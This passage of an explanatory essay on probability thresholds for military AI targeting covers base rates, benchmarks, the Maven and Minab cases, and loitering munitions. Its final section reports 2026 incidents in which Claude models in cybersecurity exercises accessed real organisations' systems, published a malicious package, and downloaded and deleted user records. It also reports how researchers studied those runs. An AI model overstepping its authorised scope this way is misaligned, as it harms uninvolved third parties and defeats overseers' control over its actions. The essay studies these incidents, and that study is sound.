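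Developers can correct for a known base rate using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

**odds in the field = odds in the test × (field base-rate odds ÷ test base-rate odds)**

In a test where half the people are fighters, a 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1. With a field base rate of 1%, the odds become 19 × (1/99), or about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. But nobody in a war knows the base rate exactly. If it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the corrected probability ranges from 9% to 28%. Even 28% is far below any defensible threshold, so the uncertainty does not change the decision here.

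For 90% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940, instead of one in twenty. If a second, equally accurate detector made independent mistakes, the probability that a flag is correct would rise from 16% to about 78% for people whom both flagged. Two programs that analyze the same blurred video rarely make independent mistakes, so the real gain could be much smaller.

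It therefore matters which error rate a force quotes. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender was the share of the people it had selected who were correctly identified, which is the relevant kind of figure for someone on the list. A force could instead quote a higher figure, such as being right about 95% of civilians, even if five in six people on its list were civilians.

### Sets of answers instead of a single probability

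Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, offers a guarantee without requiring accurate probabilities. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a truck, the set might contain "weapons", "no weapons" or both. If it contains both, the software cannot rule out either answer.

A simple version works like this:

1. Collect labelled trucks that the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them.
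2. Give each truck an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores. To be right 90% of the time, take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new truck, keep every answer whose error score would be 0.7 or less, meaning every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives the new truck a 0.6 probability of carrying weapons, the set contains both answers, because 0.6 and 0.4 are both above 0.3. At 0.85, the set contains only "weapons", because 0.15 is below 0.3.

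The method guarantees at least a 90% probability that the set for a new truck contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce many sets that contain both answers. The guarantee assumes that the new truck is exchangeable with the 99, which means that the 100 trucks were equally likely to appear in any order. The new truck's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

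The 90% is an average over all trucks. If 900 trucks in 1,000 carry weapons and the other 100 carry vegetables, a system could meet it by being right about all 900 and wrong about all 100. Developers can fix this by calibrating on vegetable trucks separately, so that the set of possible labels includes "no weapons" for at least 90% of them. The base rate still matters, because if there are 9,900 vegetable trucks, the software could still label 990 of them "weapons" and nothing else.

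An adversary can break the exchangeability assumption. If rocket crews learn that the software associates tarpaulins with weapons, they can carry rockets in open vegetable trucks while farmers keep using tarpaulins. The new trucks no longer resemble the 99, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds, and the screen shows no warning. The force using the software can also break the assumption, for example by calibrating it on ordinary road traffic and then using it only where informants have reported weapons.

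Some newer versions adjust the cut-off after every mistake and can keep the long-run error rate near its target even as conditions change, although the rate may still exceed the target in a given week. They also need the correct answer soon after each prediction, and a force may never find out what was in a truck it destroyed.

### Confidence and evidence

Haque's rule about weighty evidence exists because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In one district, soldiers have searched ten trucks of a certain type and found weapons in nine. In another, they have searched 1,000 and found weapons in 900. Both results suggest that 90% of such trucks carry weapons. But the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true share, runs from about 55% to nearly 100% in the first district and from 88% to 92% in the second. One more truck without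 weapons would lower the first estimate to 82% and barely change the second.

The economist John Maynard Keynes had already called this amount the "weight" of the evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Developers can get a partial measure of it by training several models separately and comparing their answers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
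| Truck A | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Truck B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The models agree about truck A, but the 0.60 for truck B is a reason to look again. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because five models trained on the same photographs, taken at an angle, could all make the same mistake about a truck seen from overhead.

A language model's stated confidence may have little to do with its evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this by changing parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning and checking whether its stated confidence changed too. In about 64 to 73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed. After training meant to improve calibration, the share rose to 70 to 79%. Calibration training can therefore make stated confidence more accurate on average without tying it more closely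 to the reasoning an officer reads on the screen.

### How many trials a threshold needs

Suppose testers want to show that a system wrongly clears fewer than 1% of civilian trucks for attack. They try it on 300 civilian trucks and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A clean run would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more. Statisticians express this by saying that the test supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The number of trials grows quickly if the limit is stricter or if the system makes even one mistake:

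| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The trials have to be independent, so 300 video frames of one truck count as roughly one trial. If developers choose the threshold because it produced no errors on one set of trucks, they have to test it on a different set to show that it works.

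The result applies only to the conditions tested. Four kinds of light, three heights and five regions make 60 combinations, and testing 300 trucks in each would take 18,000 trucks. Testers can save effort by pooling conditions if they have good reason to think them alike, but they should record that reason. A sample of 300 trucks from mixed conditions supports a claim only about that mix, which could be 290 trucks in daylight and ten at dusk.

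Passing the test may not be enough. If a detector with a 1% error rate on civilians checks the same 10,000 people as before, it wrongly flags 99 civilians and correctly flags 95 fighters, so about half its flags are wrong. The chance of an error also grows when one decision depends on many images. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a system that is 95% accurate on each image and inspects an object in 30 parts. If its errors are independent, it has a 78.5% chance of making at least one error per object.

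### Testing again after deployment

A rare failure can easily go undetected in 300 trials. If a certain pattern of clothing confuses a system and appears in one encounter in 500, the chance that it never appears in 300 trials is about 55%. Over a campaign with 20,000 encounters, it would appear about 40 times.

Jonathan Kwik, who co-wrote the ratio test for proportionality, argues for repeated assessment in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025). In one hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians because traditional clothing, seen from one angle, triggers a misidentification. Testers had included regional clothing but not that angle. In a second example, officers under pressure write urgent requests to a language model. The urgent wording shifts its output towards speed over accuracy, and it lists civilians as targets.

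Kwik accepts that the first deaths in each case may be accidents that no reasonable review would have prevented, but he objects to the later ones. Several platoons had similar incidents with the same drone, so the force could have spotted the problem if the platoons had reported the incidents and someone had compared the reports. He therefore proposes that armed forces review a system again as they learn more about it, and pass on what they learn to the commanders using it. He presents this as best practice and does not claim that the law already requires all of it.

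A force could apply such a check to its threshold. Suppose it confirms the contents of 40 trucks that the system had rated 95% likely to carry weapons and finds that six carried none. If the ratings were accurate, it should have found about two such trucks, and would find six or more less than 2% of the time. The force therefore has good reason to suspend the threshold and investigate.

The hardest part is finding out what the target really was. A truck full of rockets may explode again after the missile hits, which confirms the identification, but a burned-out vegetable truck may leave little evidence either way. If analysts count every unclear case as correct, the system will appear to improve as the investigations get worse. The civilian casualty surveys in Iraq and Syria found that the US military had missed many deaths, so the difficulty of establishing what was hit is a serious weakness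 in Kwik's proposal. The proposal would work better if the force also searched some of the trucks it had decided not to attack.

### Testing language models on targeting decisions

Most published tests of language models in this field examine which actions the models choose and do not collect probabilities from them. *ARMOR 2025* tests only knowledge of the rules, and average scores on its 519 multiple-choice questions ranged from 81% to 95%.

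*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, tests how models act when they are trying to win a war. In each simulation, one model plays six fictional nations in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every nation chooses up to three of 30 actions, which include diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Each of the three models played 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

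The benchmark has four measures: strikes on civilian sites, strikes on dual-use sites, the average expected civilian deaths per strike on either kind of site, and the highest expected deaths from a single strike in each simulation. The first two came out like this:

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
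| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Expected deaths per strike also rose during the simulated wars, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision would not have shown this increase.

The civilian strikes are clear breaches because the list named targets such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital". But the 17% rate is per simulated war, and each war involves up to 252 choices, so the rate per decision is far lower. With only 30 simulations, Gemini's five breaches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%, and for the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Gemini and LLaMA is statistically reliable. The expected deaths are even rougher estimates, because Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed value based on three past attacks,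 such as 210 for a hospital. Drinkall treats the results as a way to compare models, not as forecasts.

A later benchmark tests newer models on richer cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and gave them to nine models in January and February 2026. Military law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to score the answers. The table shows five of the nine:

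| Model | Compliance with the law | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, small enough for a laptop | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Refusing more often did not make a model's answers more likely to comply with the law. Compressing the Llama model to run faster reduced its compliance to 7.5%. A force that tests a large model in a data centre but puts a small, compressed one on a drone has therefore not tested the system it uses. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do so.

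The most relevant result for thresholds is that Claude Opus 4.6 made worse tactical decisions when information was missing or conflicting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of its decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, to 0.52 when they removed 60%, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with conflicting reports. The models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often based the decision on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, or picked one of the conflicting reports and ignored the other.

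The compliance scores are less certain than they look. All three judges were also among the nine models being tested. Li and colleagues compared five possible judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. When the judges used the checklists, they agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average. One judge never judged a lawful decision unlawful, but the published percentages imply that the sample included only 13 lawful decisions. By the same calculation as for the trucks, 13 trials without an error rule out only an error rate above about 21%. The checklists also set a single answer to proportionality questions on which human experts disagree.

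Armed forces keep most of their own tests secret. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the plans were wrong. At that speed, officers who once wrote and checked ten plans a day would have 4,000 to check.

### Accuracy claims and early use in Somalia

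Supporters of military AI argue that it will make attacks more accurate and their effects easier to foresee. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne 2020), a paper by a US Air Force officer, argues for pairing a human analyst with software that finds targets faster and predicts the results of a strike better. It cites a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan whose unit killed a civilian after mistaking the shoe he was holding for a grenade. A better sensor and classifier might have saved the civilian.

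Evidence from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began using AI to analyse drone video in 2017, is less encouraging. According to Air Force Times, which cites Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Thorne's proposal that people and software work together is compatible with these figures, because software with 60% accuracy can still help if it finds objects that people miss and people catch its mistakes.

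A raid in Syria in 2019 shows how that can go wrong. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the journalist Namir Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish that the people in it were fighters.

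The same article, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars in November 2026, compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
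| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven could still have contributed to the rest, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would occur about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

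The comparison cannot show what caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and strikes there no longer required near certainty that civilians would be unharmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased deaths without AI. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with others under the same rules. The data also cover only the first generation of Maven's models, which the military has since replaced.

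The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, either. A spokesperson for Palantir, the company behind the current Maven software, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply included no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

Better evidence would require the military to record, for every strike, whether AI helped identify the target, what probability it gave and who was later found to have died. Outsiders now have less information than they did in 2019. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

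## What to do when the evidence falls short

Even if the drone crew's software gives reliable probabilities, the crew still has to decide what to do about a truck rated at 0.85. Software that offers only "strike" and "do not strike" leaves out what the law usually requires in a doubtful case, which is to find out more. A lawful design has at least four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it fits | At the farmhouse |
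|---|---|---|
| Act | The evidence is strong enough and no feasible check remains | Fire |
| Look again | A fact is missing and the force can still find it out | Fly a second pass to see what is on the truck bed |
| Pass to a person | The doubt is about what a rule covers, how to weigh the harm, or which of two conflicting reports to believe | Ask a lawyer whether a man bringing lunch to the rocket crew is taking part in hostilities |
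| Hold | Nothing available will settle the doubt in time | Let the truck leave |

Hold should also be the default. If the video link drops or the officer on duty does not answer, the software should treat either one as a refusal.

### How much checking is feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible", given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps uses nearly the same words. A commander can therefore consider the danger to an aircrew or the chance of losing the target, but cannot skip a check because it is inconvenient.

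Commanders must carry out much of this duty before anyone has a target in view. They must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, according to the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing, and an officer with twenty minutes cannot build one.

In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood and hit a school. In 2004, the commission that settled claims from the war between the two countries held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, though it did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It held Eritrea liable even though it accepted that the law does not require the practically impossible and that Eritrea had to rely on some inexperienced crews.

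For fixed targets, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that feasibility requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data. How much more a force must do depends partly on how much a check would help, which can be calculated.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a correct strike is worth 1, a mistaken one costs 4, and holding is worth nothing either way. By the formula for identifying targets, the threshold is 80%. The truck at 85% passes, and striking it now is worth, on average:

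(0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 4) = 0.25

Now suppose the crew can make a conclusive check, such as a low pass that shows what is on the truck bed, at a cost of 0.1 in fuel and risk. They will strike only if the truck carries weapons, so the average value is:

(0.85 × 1) − 0.1 = 0.75

Although the truck has already passed the threshold, checking first is worth three times as much as striking at once, so the duty to verify still applies.

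With these figures, the check is the best choice whenever the probability that the truck is carrying weapons is between 10% and 97.5%. Below 10%, weapons are too unlikely to justify the check, and above 97.5%, the check prevents too few mistakes to be worthwhile. The 80% threshold applies only when no worthwhile check is available.

Real checks take time and can be wrong. These are the values for the same truck, if every check costs 0.1:

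| Choice at 85% | Average value |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.25 |
| Conclusive check | 0.75 |
| Conclusive check, 20% chance that the truck leaves first | 0.58 |
| Conclusive check, 60% chance that the truck leaves first | 0.24 |
| Check that is right 80% of the time | 0.46 |
| Check that is right 60% of the time | 0.17 |

The crew should check unless the chance of losing the truck is about 59% or more. If the check that is right 80% of the time confirms the target, the probability of weapons rises from 85% to about 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 59% and the crew holds fire. If a check were right only 55% of the time, it would be pointless, because even a contrary result would leave the probability at 82% and the crew would still strike.

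This calculation is a better reason to make a check than to skip one. At 98%, it favours striking without the low pass, but article 57 has no exemption for commanders who are already nearly sure. If a drone is overhead with fuel to spare, another look is practicable. The calculation also assumes that the 85% is sound, and no calculation on the screen can help if everyone is relying on the same false record.

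### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war uses.

According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second hit that room. A father waiting outside described a shorter sequence in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), with two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first one he heard. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could have reassessed the target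 between missiles and called off the attack.

The death toll is also uncertain. Just Security reports at least 165 dead. Iranian officials told The New York Times at least 175, and Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* describes matching some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which partly supports the lists but does not establish a total.

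The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating it from the base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The school also had a website. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, still classified the building as military. Officers at US Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

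At least three safeguards could have exposed the error:

- **The analyst's note.** In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.
- **The warnings.** Both of the military's target databases carried notices that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use, as Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, relays from CNN. Senior commanders bypassed them. Two of CNN's sources gave the reason as "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
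- **The last review.** Officers normally look over planned targets again in the final day or two. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that without older images for comparison, such reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record.

Under pressure to supply targets quickly, analysts had first updated the mobile ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers. That order makes sense because a launcher can move within the hour. But it left fixed sites with data up to ten years old, and commanders approved strikes on some of them anyway. Buildings don't move, so a short delay would usually have done little harm, although boats or weapons at the base might have moved. A current satellite image would have been a nearly conclusive check. If rechecking a site takes half an hour, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000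 sites in a ten-hour day, and the United States had weeks to prepare.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the base as adjacent to the school. Either way, the base could be a lawful target without making the school one. Just Security regards the failure to verify the target as a separate breach from the attack on a civilian building.

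AI's role is less clear. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reported roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. These accounts were anonymous and came from the first weeks, before the inquiry was finished. None of them establishes whether Maven ranked the school or displayed the old coding to anyone.

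The United States has not published its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but as of early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, Cohen reported. One official said the independent investigation replaced that review. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime, according to Yeung's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026). By mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). News outlets had not reported its release by early December.

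### Limits on the age and source of data

A decision threshold cannot catch an error in the data used to calculate the probability. If a database wrongly marks a building as military and every later step relies on that database, the software might report a 0.99 probability that the building is military. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would not change the result.

A fixed age limit on records is safer than having software gradually lower the probability that a building is military as its record ages. Once a record expires, the software should require a new check, whatever the probability. Gradual lowering depends on how quickly military buildings pass into civilian use, and nobody is likely to know that rate for naval bases in southern Iran. Suppose a building was certainly military in 2013. If 2% of military buildings become civilian each year, the chance that it is still military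 in 2026 is 0.98¹³, or 77%, which is below the 80% threshold. At 1% a year, the chance is 88%, which is above the threshold.

An entry's age should run from when someone last observed the site, not from when someone last edited or copied the entry. Otherwise, moving a 2013 record into a new database in 2025 would make it look recent. The American 90-day limit on imagery used in harm estimates shows that forces can work with such rules.

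Before Minab, commanders bypassed warnings about the age of target records, so an expired record should block a strike until someone renews it. An armed force may want an exception for emergencies, but a named officer should have to justify it for each target. A blanket waiver for the opening day of a war would remove the limit when it is most needed. Under this rule, some genuine military targets would survive the first wave.

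The design should also require at least one recent source that does not depend on the original record, and should search for evidence that the record is wrong. A DIA entry, coordinates derived from it and a Maven screen displaying it are one source, just as seven calls to the same informant near Kunduz were. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for people to review. This would probably have worked at Minab, where the school had a public website. But an enemy could invent a school online, so a listing should prompt another review, not settle the building's status.

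### Passing the case to a person

A person can notice things that software was not designed to notice, but only with enough time and information. The average time per case is:

**reviewers × hours worked ÷ cases**

Ten officers working ten hours each can spend an hour on each of 100 cases. If software raises the number of cases to 3,000, they have two minutes for each. Central Command had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, twelve days into the war, or nearly 460 a day. Cooper said that people always made the final decisions, and that AI could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds. How long officers spent on each target is not public. The 20 seconds reported for each Lavender review is too short for anyone to compare old and new satellite images.

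In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. If the classification had been right, they could have died by holding fire, so their power to veto the shot gave them little choice.

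More time does not remove automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without an automated aid missed about 3% of the events they had to respond to. Students with an aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, even though their instruments showed those events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

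Expertise helps, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | about 20% |
| Very experienced | about 82% | about 46% |

If software proposed 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and targeting officers did as well as the very experienced radiologists, the officers would miss about 54 of the errors. The true figure could be higher or lower, since reading a breast scan is a different task from reviewing drone video.

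*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, came closer to the military problem. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, identified one from memory, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not soldiers, and the images were deliberately hard to remember. Still, they had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's. That is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, and it may help, but it is not sufficient.

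Training people about AI has mixed effects. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at catching its errors.

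To measure whether its reviewers catch errors, a force can mix cases with known mistakes into their work, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The planted cases must have no route to an actual weapon. If reviewers reject only 40 of 100 false targets, the force should treat their approval as a weak check and slow the flow of cases.

Reviewers also need evidence that the software did not use. An officer who saw only the old coding for the Minab school could have spent an hour on it and still approved the strike. The request for review should therefore state the specific doubt, for example "the last image is seven years old and a fence may have gone up since", and attach the images, rather than show a score beside an "approve" button, which encourages reviewers to agree.

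### Weapons that search for hours

A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, can circle for hours searching for radar signals. If nobody supervises the weapon after launch, the estimate of who is nearby becomes less reliable from then on.

Suppose a drone has confirmed that an area is empty of civilians, and that civilians arrive independently, on average one per square kilometre every 20 hours. The chance that nobody has entered is:

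**e^(−0.05 × area × time)**

Here *e* is about 2.718, the area is in square kilometres and the time is in hours.

| Search area | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 4 km² | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 25 km² | 29% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Time and area have the same effect in this formula, so limiting only one is not enough. If the commander requires a 90% chance that the area is still empty, the area in square kilometres multiplied by the time in hours cannot exceed about 2.1. The weapon may search one square kilometre for two hours, or four square kilometres for half an hour. A civilian in the area is not necessarily near the target, so the chance of harm is smaller than the chance that a civilian has entered. But civilians seldom arrive independently. When one family flees along a road, others follow, and a quiet area can fill within minutes.

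In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and at what scale. It also proposed restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting their use to situations where civilians are not present, and banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Limiting the type of target reduces the risk that a target is no longer military when the weapon strikes. A military radar will still be a military radar in six hours, whereas a pickup truck that was carrying rockets may be carrying a family. Limits on time and area are still needed for the radar, because by then it may be parked beside a block of flats.

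The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or seek further input from an operator. It sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres, which leaves more room for judgement, and a commander expecting an easy search could authorise a very long one. But it builds into the weapon two of the other outcomes, holding and passing the decision to a person.

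A data link allows a third option, since an operator can look at the area again and renew the permission. Because enemies often jam such links, the permission should expire unless the operator renews it, so that a jammed weapon stops searching instead of continuing on its last instructions. The weapon also needs a safe place to come down, because one that runs out of fuel over a town can kill people even if it never selected a target.

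## Setting thresholds for software agents outside war

A software agent doing ordinary computer work has the same four options as the drone crew: act, look again, pass the case to a person, or hold. It can usually wait, because it rarely loses its chance to act after twenty minutes. But it may be unable to tell whether its next action will affect someone outside the task, and several agents handled that uncertainty badly in 2026.

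### The 2026 incidents

The AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, attacking a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access, and they got into the systems of real organisations.

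| Model | How its written reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then reached a security company's data |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, for most of the run | Broke into an outside company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
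| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted some |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Entered an outsider's system after trying to abandon the task |

The models had good reason to assume at first that everything was simulated, because their instructions said so, such exercises often contain realistic detail, and nobody had told them which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called their belief "arguably" reasonable. In September, Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after studying how the models handled the evidence they came across later.

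The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the items came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model commented only unprompted. But the original model made no comment on the question for only 27% of its actions, and for 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

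In the next experiment, the researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside its assigned environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. Since its greater stated doubt did not change its behaviour, a threshold that existed only in its instructions might have made no difference. A flat statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

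Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation, largely because the company was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that it had none. More evidence that the company was real hardly affected its behaviour, but a notice prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read data.

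The agent needs to estimate the probability that a system belongs to someone who has not agreed to the action. A threshold on whether the system is real would therefore have missed part of the problem.

### The reasonable person and Hand's formula

The civilian counterpart of the reasonable commander is the reasonable person of negligence law, who takes ordinary care not to injure others. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

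Mythos 5 would do poorly by that standard. In July, Anthropic observed that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths the model went to that this was no longer just an exercise.

The American judge Learned Hand later expressed the idea in algebra. The case before Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, concerned the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and sank. The attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day, and reduced the owner's compensation. A precaution is owed, on his formula, when:

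**B < P × L**

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Hand did not assign a number to any of them.

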